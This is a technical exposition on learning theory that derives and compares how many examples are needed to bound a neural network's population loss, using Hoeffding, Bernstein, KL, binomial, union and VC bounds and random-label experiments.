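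Haghtalab and colleagues give another explanation of why smoothing helps. They prove that the log loss concentrates, with a sample size that grows only as a power of ln N, if the predictor gives every outcome at least c/N times its true probability, for some constant c. Calibrated predictors, for which outcomes with predicted probability t have true probability t on average, satisfy this condition. However, nobody can check calibration exactly without knowing the true distribution. Smoothing guarantees the condition because p′ is at least α/V and no true probability exceeds 1.

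### Choosing α

A larger α narrows the range but raises the loss of a good model. Because p′ is at least (1 − α)p, smoothing adds at most log₂(1/(1 − α)) bits to the loss on any token. It lowers the loss on tokens with a probability below 1/V.

The table shows both drawbacks for a fixed model, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 10,000 independent documents. The tolerance comes from the one-sided inequality with δ = 0.05, and all losses are in bits.

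| α | Range B | Tolerance | Most that smoothing adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 28.90 | 0.3538 | 0.0001 | 0.3539 |
| 0.001 | 25.58 | 0.3131 | 0.0014 | 0.3145 |
| 0.01 | 22.25 | 0.2723 | 0.0145 | 0.2868 |
| 0.1 | 18.79 | 0.2299 | 0.1520 | 0.3819 |
| 0.5 | 15.62 | 0.1911 | 1.0000 | 1.1911 |

The range depends on α only through a logarithm. Raising α from 0.0001 to 0.1 multiplies the share of uniform noise by 1,000 but reduces the range by only a third. The added loss grows roughly in proportion to α, so it is negligible when α is small but becomes the main effect as α grows.

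The best α has a neat form. If the +1 inside the logarithm is dropped, which makes almost no difference for a large vocabulary, setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

α = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This α equals the tolerance that the same sample would give for a loss with B = 1. It is about 0.012 for 10,000 documents and 0.0012 for a million, so a larger sample needs less smoothing. For a fixed model, α = 0.1 would suit a sample of about 150 documents. Models evaluated on their own training data have a larger statistical term, so a larger α suits them.

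The calculation uses the worst case for the added loss, so a user may prefer to try several values of α on the data. Lotfi and colleagues try eight values from 0.0001 to 0.5 and find the lowest bound at an intermediate α. This doesn't require retraining the model, but the bound has to account for the choice. With a fixed model, a union bound over eight values replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(8/δ), which widens the tolerance by 30% at δ = 0.05. The formula above avoids this widening because it fixes α before anyone looks at the sample.

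### Assuming something about the tail

The remaining remedies keep the original loss and replace the known range with an assumption about how often large losses occur. The strongest common assumption is that the loss is sub-Gaussian, meaning that for some number s and every λ,

E[exp(λ(ℓ − L(h)))] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2).

Hoeffding's lemma gives this inequality for a bounded loss, with s = B/2. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so n ≥ 2s² ln(2/δ)/ε² examples suffice. It is hard to justify assuming that such an s exists. Even squared Gaussian noise fails the condition, because the left-hand side is infinite for large enough λ. Lotfi and colleagues consider the tail behaviour of a language model's log loss too poorly understood to support this assumption.

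A weaker assumption is that the loss has a finite variance σ². Chebyshev's inequality then gives n ≥ σ²/(ε²δ) for the plain average. The required sample size still grows like 1/ε², but it grows like 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, report that this is essentially the best guarantee for the plain average when only the variance is known to be finite. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, find the same poor dependence on δ in many published bounds for trained predictors with unbounded losses.

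Chebyshev's inequality is needlessly pessimistic if the user only wants to rule out a sample that flatters the network. A loss that is never negative can push the average far too high, but not easily far too low. For x ≥ 0, e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. Applying this to the loss in place of Hoeffding's lemma gives

P( L(h) − L_n(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp( −nε²/(2M) ),

where M is again the expected squared loss. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) uses the underlying inequality to bound the loss of predictors with an unlimited range. The sample size is n ≥ 2M ln(1/δ)/ε², with a logarithm in δ and no limit on the loss.

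For a two-sided guarantee with a logarithm in δ, the user has to replace the plain average with another estimate. The median of means is the easiest to explain:

1. Split the sample into k blocks of equal size, with k equal to 8 ln(1/δ) rounded up.
2. Average the losses within each block.
3. Report the median of the block averages.

By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average is within 2σ√(k/n) of the population loss with probability at least 3/4. The median can miss by more than that only if at least half of the blocks do. Each block counts as 1 if it misses and 0 if it doesn't, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that at least half miss by e^(−k/8). Lugosi and Mendelson bound the resulting error by σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n).

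Olivier Catoni's estimator has a better constant. The plain average is the number y for which the differences ℓᵢ − y add up to zero. Catoni applies a function that grows only logarithmically to each scaled difference before adding them up, so one enormous loss has little effect on the estimate. The estimator's error is about σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n), and Lugosi and Mendelson note that no estimator can improve the constant √2. But the user has to know σ², or an upper bound on it, to set the scale.

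For the photograph that turns up once in 10,000 with a loss of 100, both the variance and M are about 1. A tolerance of 0.01 then requires these samples:

| Method | What the user must know | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, Hoeffding | loss at most 100 | 184 million | 725 million |
| Plain average, Chebyshev | variance | 200,000 | 10 billion |
| Plain average, one-sided | expected squared loss | 60,000 | 276,000 |
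| Median of means | variance | 959,000 | 4.4 million |
| Catoni's estimator | variance | 74,000 | 290,000 |

At δ = 0.05, the median of means needs more data than the plain average with Chebyshev's inequality, because its bound has a large constant. It needs less data only when δ falls below about 0.006.

Another option is to discard or cut back the most extreme losses before averaging. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a version that uses half of the sample to choose the cut-offs and the other half to compute the average. Its error is also of order σ√(ln(1/δ)/n), and *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) proves a similar result for the classical trimmed mean. Unlike clamping at a fixed threshold, these methods estimate the original population loss, because the cut-offs move outwards as the sample grows.

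All of these estimates still require outside knowledge, because a sample of 5,000 zeros reveals neither the variance nor the largest loss. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that every estimator has some distribution with variance σ² on which it misses by more than σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ. Their proof uses a rare large value that the sample does not contain. The user also has to choose δ in advance, since it determines the number of blocks or the scale. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (2015) shows that no single estimator can achieve this kind of error over a wide range of δ for all distributions with finite variance.

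If the variance is infinite, the required sample size also grows faster as ε shrinks. Suppose the loss has finite moments only up to order 1 + a, for some a between 0 and 1. Lugosi and Mendelson show that the median of means then has an error of order (ln(1/δ)/n)^(a/(1+a)), and that no estimator can achieve a better rate. For a = 1/2, the error shrinks like the cube root of 1/n, so the required sample size grows like 1/ε³, and halving ε takes eight times as many examples instead of four.

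## Why the formula fails for the network that was trained

If we average a network's loss over its own training examples, the formula for a fixed network can be wrong by almost the full range of the loss. Clamping, smoothing and robust averages do not help, because they deal with losses that are too large.

### How training breaks the proof

Suppose a program stores 1,000 photographs with their labels. It returns the stored label when a new photograph matches a stored one, and otherwise answers "not cat". Its empirical loss on the 1,000 photographs is 0. If half of the photographs from the source show cats and no photograph ever appears twice, its population loss is 0.5. For 1,000 examples and a network fixed before they are drawn, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap of 0.05 or more to 1.3%, but this program is built from its examples and has a gap of 0.5 on every sample.

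The proof of the inequality assumes that the losses on the examples are independent and have expected value L(h). The program's losses are all 0, so they are trivially independent, but their expected value is 0 instead of 0.5. Ordinary training breaks both conditions. The trained network ĥ depends on every example, so swapping one photograph can change the loss on all the others. Training also pushes the losses on the sample below the network's losses on new photographs.

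Training photographs, unlike test photographs, carry information about ĥ. Given ĥ, the training sample must be one that leads to ĥ, and ĥ tends to do well on such samples.

Zhao proves an exact formula for the average size of the resulting error. Let z′ᵢ be a fresh example, and let ĥᵢ be the network that the same training method produces after z′ᵢ replaces the i-th training example. Then

E[L(ĥ) − L_n(ĥ)] = (1/n) · Σᵢ E[ ℓ(ĥ, z′ᵢ) − ℓ(ĥᵢ, z′ᵢ) ].

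The first loss on the right is measured on an example outside ĥ's training set, so its expected value equals that of L(ĥ). The second is the loss of ĥᵢ on one of its own training examples. Since the altered sample has the same distribution as the original, the average of this second loss over i has the same expected value as L_n(ĥ). The expected generalization gap is therefore the expected drop in an example's loss when it is included in the training set. This drop is zero for a fixed network and 0.5 for the lookup program.

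### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether real training methods can behave like a lookup table. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time. They kept the settings from the runs with true labels and used no explicit regularization, meaning no added techniques to reduce overfitting.

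Random labels are independent of the photographs, so every network, however it was chosen, mislabels a new example from this source with probability 0.9, which is its population loss. The table gives the error rates, in percent, of networks trained without explicit regularization.

| Network | Weights | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
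|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0 | 14.25 | 0 | 90.22 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0 | 23.93 | 0.18 | 90.14 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 0 | 47.61 | 0 | 89.52 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 0 | 49.49 | 0.66 | 89.39 |

With random labels, the Inception network has an empirical loss of 0 and a population loss of 0.9. For a fixed network, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a tolerance of 0.0061, so the actual gap is about 150 times the tolerance. A network fixed in advance has a 1 in 10^50,000 chance of matching all 50,000 random labels.

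Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels and got 0.11% of the test photographs right. With two common regularizers, weight decay and dropout, it still learned 91.18%. The small AlexNet, however, failed to converge on random labels with weight decay.

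For the Inception network, the gap rose from 14 to 90 percentage points when random labels replaced the true ones, while the architecture, training method and number of examples stayed the same. Any bound that depends only on those three things must be at least 90 points, which makes it useless for the true labels too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point using training error. If the networks that training could reach formed a simple class, the gap would be small, and the error on the randomly labeled training set would also have been close to the unavoidable 90%.

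People disagree about how surprising this is. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the CIFAR-10 result with a Gaussian process, a much older method for fitting functions to data. Zhang and colleagues used a kernel method without regularization to fit the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, exactly, and its test error was 1.2%. So methods outside deep learning can also fit noise and still generalize well on real data. Wilson concludes that existing theory can handle the phenomenon if the bound's penalty is smaller for some networks than for others. But he agrees with Zhang and colleagues that bounds based only on how many labellings a class can fit do not explain it.

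### A union bound over a finite class

Choosing the network with the fewest errors on the sample is enough to invalidate the formula, even if no weights are adjusted. Suppose 1,000 networks are fixed in advance, make mistakes independently of each other, and each have an error rate of exactly one half. Any one of them has about a 0.09% chance of making at most 34 errors on 100 photographs, but the best of the 1,000 makes at most 34 errors in about 59% of samples. Its population loss is still 0.5, so the gap in those samples is at least 0.16, while the formula for a single network gives a tolerance of 0.136 at δ = 0.05.

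The repair is to require that the sample be good for all the candidates at once. Let H be a finite class of networks, chosen before anyone draws the sample, that contains every network that training could produce. For each network in H, Hoeffding's inequality limits the total probability of the samples that misjudge it by ε or more. The union bound adds up these probabilities:

P( some h in H has |L_n(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2nε²/B²),

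where |H| is the number of networks in the class. Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ gives

n ≥ B² ( ln|H| + ln(2/δ) ) / (2ε²).

If every network in H has an empirical loss within the tolerance of its population loss, then so does ĥ, however the training method used the sample to choose it. With 100 photographs and 1,000 networks, the tolerance becomes 0.23, which is enough to cover the gap for the network chosen in the example.

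The formula is the one for a fixed network with δ/|H| in place of δ. A short list of candidates is therefore cheap. With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the sample sizes are:

| Networks in the class | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18,445 |
| 10 | 29,958 |
| 1,000 | 52,984 |
| 1,000,000 | 87,522 |

The class H has to include everything the data could have led the user to try. Someone who trains one architecture, dislikes the training loss and switches to a second needs an H that contains both sets of networks. If the two sets are the same size, including both adds only ln 2 to the numerator.

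Published versions of the bound differ in their constants. The Princeton lecture notes *Theory of Deep Learning* print a tolerance of 2√((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n) for losses between 0 and 1. That is 2√2 times what their own proof gives, so solving it for n gives eight times as many examples as the proof requires. The notes do warn that they are a bit sloppy with constants.

### Counting weights

A network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, but a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. With 32 bits per weight and p weights, an architecture can represent at most 2^(32p) different networks, so ln|H| is at most 32p · ln 2, or about 22.18p. Each weight adds 22.18 to the numerator, about six times as much as the ln(2/δ) term at δ = 0.05.

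Suppose we have the 60,000 training examples of MNIST and a generous tolerance of 0.1. The numerator can then be at most 2 · 60,000 · 0.1² = 1,200. Subtracting ln 40 and dividing by 22.18 gives a limit of 53 weights. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a single unit that takes them all as input has 785 weights, including its bias. The table shows the required sample size for networks of several sizes, with B = 1 and δ = 0.05.

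| Weights | Examples for ε = 0.1 | Examples for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 58,964 | 5.9 million |
| 785 | 871,000 | 87 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 billion | 111 billion |
| 1,649,402 (small Inception) | 1.8 billion | 183 billion |

With 60,000 examples, the tolerance exceeds 1 for any network with 5,410 or more weights, so the bound is vacuous. For the small Inception network, trained on 50,000 photographs, the tolerance is about 19.

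Using fewer bits per weight reduces the required number of examples in proportion. A network with a million 8-bit weights needs about 28 billion examples at ε = 0.01. *Theory of Deep Learning* suggests rounding a trained network to 8 bits and checking that it still does well on the training set. The guarantee then covers the rounded copy, not the original.

Not all of a weight's 32 bits are useful for memorising data. For language models trained on random data, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports a capacity of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight, and changing the numerical precision moved the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses the same kind of measurement on a family of small transformers and finds about 0.78 bits per weight. If a weight counted for 3.6 bits, 60,000 examples would be enough for 479 weights at a tolerance of 0.1, and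 a million weights at a tolerance of 0.01 would need 12.5 billion examples. These figures are only illustrations, because the experiments measure how much information training put into the weights, and that does not set an upper limit on the number of different networks that training could produce.

The union bound is also quite loose because it adds the probabilities of the bad samples as if they never overlapped, while two networks that differ in the last bit of one weight have nearly the same bad samples. Removing duplicate networks barely helps. In the network with one hidden layer from the experiments above, the 512 hidden units can be reordered without changing what the network computes, but allowing for this lowers ln|H| by only about 2,700 out of 27 million. Another approach is to count only a finite set of representative networks, chosen so that every other network is within a small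 distance ρ of one of them. If the weight vector has length at most 1 and nearby networks have similar losses, each weight adds roughly ln(2/ρ) to the log of the set's size. For ρ = 0.001 this is 7.6 instead of 22.18, but the total is still proportional to the number of weights.

### Counting labellings instead of networks

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, consider the number of stored bits a useful rough estimate, but object that it depends on how a computer represents numbers. A better count is based on the networks' outputs on the examples rather than on their weights.

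Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat" if its brightness is below a threshold. There are infinitely many such classifiers, one for each threshold, but on m photographs of different brightness they produce only m + 1 of the 2^m possible labellings, because all thresholds between two adjacent brightness values give the same answers. The growth function G(m) of a class H is the largest number of labellings that H can produce on any m inputs.

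For the zero–one loss, the growth function can take the place of |H|. The proof runs as follows:

1. Draw a second, imaginary sample of n examples. Its average loss is close to the population loss, so a large gap between empirical and population loss usually means a large gap between the two samples.
2. Fix the 2n examples. Networks that answer alike on all of them are now interchangeable, and at most G(2n) groups remain.
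3. Swap the two members of each pair at random between the samples. For each group, the chance that this produces a large difference is exponentially small in n.
4. Apply the union bound to the groups.

One classical version of the result, by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is

P( some h in H has |L_n(h) − L(h)| > ε ) ≤ 4 G(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

For the brightness thresholds, with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the classical bound gives a tolerance of 0.046. Counting the thresholds that fit into 32 bits gives 0.015. The classical bound is looser because it has worse constants, but it holds for real-valued thresholds on any machine.

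A class shatters a set of m inputs if it can label them in all 2^m ways, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. The thresholds have d = 1, since no threshold labels the darker of two photographs "not cat" and the brighter one "cat". Once m exceeds d, the growth function stops doubling with each further input, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits it to (em/d)^d, which grows only as a power of m. With this limit, the bound above needs about 44 examples per unit of VC dimension even to bring its tolerance below 1, and about 8,600 per unit to reach 0.1. Sharper proofs reduce the sample to order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a lower bound of the same order, so only the constant factor is unsettled.

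The VC dimension need not equal the number of weights. The classifiers sign(sin(ax)) have a single weight a, yet they shatter sets of any size, because a large a makes the sine oscillate fast enough to match any labels on suitably chosen points. If a is stored in 32 bits, there are at most 2^32 such classifiers, so they can shatter at most 32 points. By the same reasoning, any architecture with p 32-bit weights has VC dimension at most 32p.

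### The VC dimension of neural networks

The simplest networks to analyse have units that output only a sign. A unit with k inputs can label N points in at most (eN)^(k+1) ways. Multiplying over all units gives at most (eN)^p labellings for a network with p weights, biases included. To shatter N points, the network must produce all 2^N labellings, so 2^N ≤ (eN)^p, and N can be at most of order p ln p, regardless of depth.

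Depth does matter for units of the kind that most modern networks use. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, showed that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between

c · WL log(W/L) and C · WL log W

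for some constants c and C. Unless the number of layers is close to the number of weights, both ends have the same order. Their lower bound comes from a network that stores labels in the binary digits of its weights. The first layer selects the weight that holds the label of the given input, and the later layers strip off its digits a few at a time until they reach the right one. Deeper networks can read more digits per weight. The construction relies on weights of high precision in a very particular arrangement, which nobody expects training to find.

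Zhang and colleagues give a simpler construction, which shows that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each (d here is the input size, not the VC dimension). The first d weights project the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide. Each of the n hidden units has a threshold just below one projected input, so it is zero for all inputs further down the line. The n output weights can then be set one at a time. The first fits the first label, the second fits the second label without changing the first, and so on. Inputs in the CIFAR-10 experiments have 2,352 numbers each, so this construction needs 102,352 weights to fit any labels on 50,000 of them.

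The VC dimension of a network is typically at least its number of weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that 72 hidden units in a fully connected first layer are therefore enough to make VC bounds vacuous on MNIST. With 784 pixels, those units have 56,448 weights, more than the 55,000 training images. They also computed the best known upper limits on the VC dimension for networks of ordinary size, which were 26 million for a network with 471,000 weights and 187 million for one with 2.4 million weights. For the smaller network, the argument from 32-bit storage gives a tighter upper limit of about 15 million, still some 270 times the number of images.

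### What these bounds guarantee

The union bound and the VC bounds establish uniform convergence: the empirical and population losses agree within ε for every network in the class at once. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David stress that the sample size also has to work for every data distribution. With that many samples, the guarantee holds regardless of the optimiser, the starting weights or the stopping time. It holds even if an opponent looks at the sample and then picks the network in H with the largest gap between the two losses.

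The bound has to hold for every distribution, including photographs with random labels, on which the Inception network has a gap of 0.9 at 50,000 examples. Any such bound for that architecture and training method must therefore be at least 0.9 at that sample size.

Changing the training method would not remove the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if a class shatters some set of 2n inputs, then for every training method there is a distribution on which some network in the class makes no errors, yet the network trained on n examples has a population loss of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof gives the 2n inputs equal probability and considers every way of labelling them. The n training examples leave at least half of the inputs unseen and carry no information about their labels, so the population loss averages at least 1/4 over the labellings. Zhang and colleagues'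 construction shatters 100,000 inputs of CIFAR-10's cropped size with 202,352 weights. For a class that contains those networks, no training method can use 50,000 examples to guarantee a population loss below 1/8 for every distribution with δ below 1/7, even when some network in the class makes no errors.

Real photographs are much easier than this worst case, but a bound can benefit from that only by giving up some generality. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity give up a little, because they depend on the inputs but ignore their true labels. Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, the best network in the class matches random yes-or-no labels on inputs drawn from D. In Zhao's version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class has a gap of at most twice this complexity plus √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). The random-label experiments come close to measuring this complexity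 directly, and because the networks fit the labels almost perfectly, the bound on the gap is about 1. A useful bound for such networks therefore has to depend on which network training produced, for example through the size of its weights or a penalty that differs between networks.

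## How the required sample grows as the tolerance shrinks

If the required sample grows like (1/ε)^k as the tolerance ε shrinks, k is the accuracy exponent. Hoeffding's formula has an exponent of 2, which cannot be lowered when the error rate is near one half. But if a network errs on only one photograph in 1,000, the variance of its zero–one loss is 0.000999, about 250 times smaller than the 1/4 that Hoeffding's inequality allows for, so the exponent can drop to 1.

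### Rare errors and a fixed network

Bernstein's inequality keeps the variance σ² of the loss. For a fixed network and a loss range B,

P( |L_n(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −nε² / (2σ² + 2Bε/3) ),

so the sample size is

n ≥ ( 2σ²/ε² + 2B/(3ε) ) · ln(2/δ).

Only the 1/ε² term depends on the variance. The 1/ε term is larger when ε exceeds 3σ²/B, which is roughly three times the error rate for the zero–one loss. The table gives two-sided sample sizes at δ = 0.05 for a network with a true error rate of 0.001.

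| Tolerance ε | Hoeffding | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 320 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 million | 9,830 |
| 0.0001 | 184 million | 762,000 |

In the Bernstein column, a tolerance ten times smaller requires 31 times as many photographs at the first step and 77 times as many at the next. The factor approaches 100 as ε falls further, so once the tolerance is much smaller than the error rate, the required sample grows as 1/ε², as it does under Hoeffding's bound. Bernstein's bound still requires fewer photographs than Hoeffding's.

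The drawback is that the user has to know the variance, which here means knowing the error rate that the test is supposed to measure. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) form of Chernoff's bound avoids this. It repeats the exponential argument behind Hoeffding's inequality, but for a zero–one loss with error rate p it uses the exact value E[exp(λX)] = 1 − p + p·exp(λ) in place of Hoeffding's lemma. For any q below p, the result is

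P( L_n(h) ≤ q ) ≤ exp( −n · kl(q‖p) ), where kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Since kl(q‖p) is never less than 2(p − q)², the kl bound is never worse than Hoeffding's. Its upper limit on the population loss is the largest p for which kl(L_n(h)‖p) is at most ln(1/δ)/n, where L_n(h) is the observed empirical loss. The bound also holds for any loss between 0 and 1, because exp(λx) is convex in x and so lies below the straight line used in the zero–one case.

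For the zero–one loss, the number of errors in n independent photographs follows a binomial distribution, which gives an exact upper limit on the error rate without an inequality. The limit is the error rate p at which the probability of getting at most the observed number of errors is δ. Clopper and Pearson published these limits in 1934. The next table compares one-sided upper limits for 10,000 test photographs and δ = 0.05, including the empirical Bernstein limit, which is explained further on.

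| Errors in 10,000 | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | KL | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22% | 0.086% | 0.030% | 0.030% |
| 10 | 1.32% | 0.27% | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 2.22% | 1.36% | 1.26% | 1.18% |
| 5,000 | 51.22% | 51.44% | 51.22% | 50.83% |

Hoeffding's limit is about 40 times too high when there are no errors, but the methods hardly differ at 5,000 errors, where the variance is at its maximum.

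### Tests with no errors

The row with no errors has a simple formula. A network with error rate p passes n independent photographs without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that is at most δ, a clean test rules out an error rate of p or more. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/p.

To certify an error rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, the user needs 2,995 photographs and no errors on any of them. Hoeffding's one-sided formula at ε = 0.001 requires about 1.5 million. Certifying 0.01% takes 29,956 error-free photographs, about ten times as many, so the required sample grows inversely with the error rate. People often remember this result as the rule of three: after n successes and no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence.

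A sample of 2,995 photographs is enough only if the network makes no errors on it. A network with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, does so only 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.01% does so 74% of the time. A user who expects an occasional error can plan a larger test, which allows one error in 4,742 photographs or two in 6,294.

The user has to choose the plan before seeing the results. Suppose someone plans for no errors in 2,995 photographs, finds one error, and then extends the test to 4,742 photographs, hoping for no more. With this approach, a network with an error rate of exactly 0.1% is certified about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

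### Intervals for other bounded losses

When the loss takes values between the extremes, the binomial distribution no longer applies, and the user has to estimate the variance from the sample. Empirical Bernstein bounds do this. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) quotes the version of Maurer and Pontil from 2009, which for a loss range B reads

L(h) ≤ L_n(h) + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7B ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

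with probability at least 1 − δ, where V is the sample variance. The range now multiplies only a term that shrinks like 1/n.

The cross-entropy of a language model smoothed with α = 0.1 has a range of about 18.8 bits, and 10,000 independent documents give a Hoeffding tolerance of 0.23 bits. If the documents' losses have a standard deviation of 1 bit, the empirical Bernstein tolerance for the same documents is 0.043 bits. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 28 times as many documents to match it.

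For small samples, however, the empirical Bernstein bound can be looser than Hoeffding's. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that this happens at any variance if the empirical Bernstein bound's last term alone exceeds Hoeffding's tolerance. With ln(2/δ) in both formulas and δ = 0.05, that is true for every sample of 42 or fewer. In a numerical comparison in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), empirical Bernstein is also looser at small samples but is competitive at every variance by a sample size of 10,000.

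Betting methods adapt to the variance differently. For each candidate value m of the average loss, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money. Before each example, the gambler picks a stake λ based on the earlier examples, limited so that the money can never go negative. The loss x then multiplies the money by 1 + λ(x − m). If m is the true average, every bet is fair and the expected amount of money stays at 1, so by Markov's inequality the chance of finishing with 1/δ or more is at most δ. The confidence interval consists of every m for which the gambler finishes with less than 1/δ. When the losses vary little, a good gambler stakes more and rules out wrong values of m after fewer examples.

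With fair bets, the chance that the money *ever* reaches 1/δ is also at most δ, so the user may watch the results come in and stop at any time. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a betting version of Hoeffding's inequality that holds at every sample size at once. At 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, its tolerance for a loss between 0 and 1 is about 0.025, compared with 0.0136 for a sample size fixed in advance.

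For a fixed sample of independent losses between 0 and 1, the strongest current choice seems to be an interval that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005, whose validity Vlassis and Thomas proved only in 2026. To get its upper limit:

1. Add one imaginary example with the largest possible loss, 1.
2. Give the n + 1 losses random weights that add up to 1, with every such set of weights equally likely, and compute the weighted average.
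3. Over all random weights, take the value that the weighted average stays below with probability 1 − δ.

Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, show that their interval gives exactly the Clopper–Pearson limits for zero–one losses and matches the width of the normal approximation for large samples. It was the shortest interval in all their comparisons, which included several betting methods, although those simulations averaged only a few repetitions. With 1,000 losses bunched around 0.5 (standard deviation about 0.08), their 95% intervals had an average width of 0.011. Hoeffding's interval has a width of 0.086 and would need about 60 times as many examples to be as narrow.

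Gaffke's interval requires independent losses. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) notes that it can fail under martingale dependence, where each loss has the same expected value given the earlier ones but may otherwise depend on them. Betting intervals remain valid under this kind of dependence.

Exact binomial limits are the right choice for an error rate on a fixed test set. Langford argued in 2005 that they should be the standard way to report classification results, and there is still no good reason to prefer anything looser. Gaffke's interval serves the same purpose for other bounded losses, and betting-based intervals suit anyone who wants to look at the results as labels arrive. Hoeffding's formula is still useful for planning when nothing is known about the error rate. Someone who uses it to choose a sample of 18,445 photographs can report the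 exact limits afterwards, since these are never wider.

### Training when a perfect predictor exists

The exponent can drop in a similar way for a trained network. If a finite class H, fixed before the sample is drawn, contains a network with zero population loss, then training can always find a network in H with no errors on the sample. That network may still have a population error rate above ε.

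Any particular bad network gets through n examples without an error with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). There are at most |H| bad networks, so by the union bound the chance that any of them looks perfect is at most |H| exp(−εn). Setting this to δ gives

n ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε.

If one of 1,000 networks is a perfect predictor, 991 examples are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Without a perfect predictor, the goal becomes a population loss within ε of the best network's. Hoeffding's bound guarantees this by keeping every network's empirical loss within ε/2 of its population loss, which takes 211,933 examples. Part of the increase is slack in the bound, but growth of order 1/ε² is unavoidable if the best network errs often, because distinguishing error rates of ½ − ε and ½ + ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels.

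The derivation needs the perfect predictor only to ensure that training can reach zero errors. The conclusion holds for any network in H that makes no errors on the sample. Deep networks often make none on their training data, but the result doesn't help them. For the small Inception network with 32-bit weights and 50,000 photographs, the ratio ln|H|/n is about 732. Hoeffding's tolerance was the square root of half that ratio, about 19, while the new limit is the ratio itself. Reducing the exponent from 2 to 1 lowers the limit only when the ratio is below one half, that is, when the class is already small for the sample.

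For infinite classes, the VC dimension d replaces ln|H|. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) gives the optimal sample size as order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε when the class contains a perfect predictor and order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² when it does not.

### Clean labels are not enough

Even when a fixed target function produces the labels without noise, the required sample size can still grow as 1/ε². *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, allowing the target function to lie outside the class. The required sample size depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its members disagree. It is of order 1/ε² when K is infinite and, leaving out the VC dimension and logarithms, about K^(1/3)/ε when K is finite.

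This is because memorising the sample gives the learner only the labels of the inputs in it. The lower bound spreads a small total probability evenly over many rare inputs and fixes each one's label with a single flip of a slightly biased coin. The class contains one predictor that outputs 1 on all the rare inputs and another that outputs 0. The labels are fixed but look like noise to the learner, which has to detect which predictor is slightly better from the few rare inputs it has seen.

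Neural networks on real-valued inputs generally have infinite diameter. On a computer, the number of possible inputs K is finite, but this helps little. At ε = 0.01, K^(1/3)/ε is smaller than 1/ε² only if K is under a million, and there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible MNIST images.

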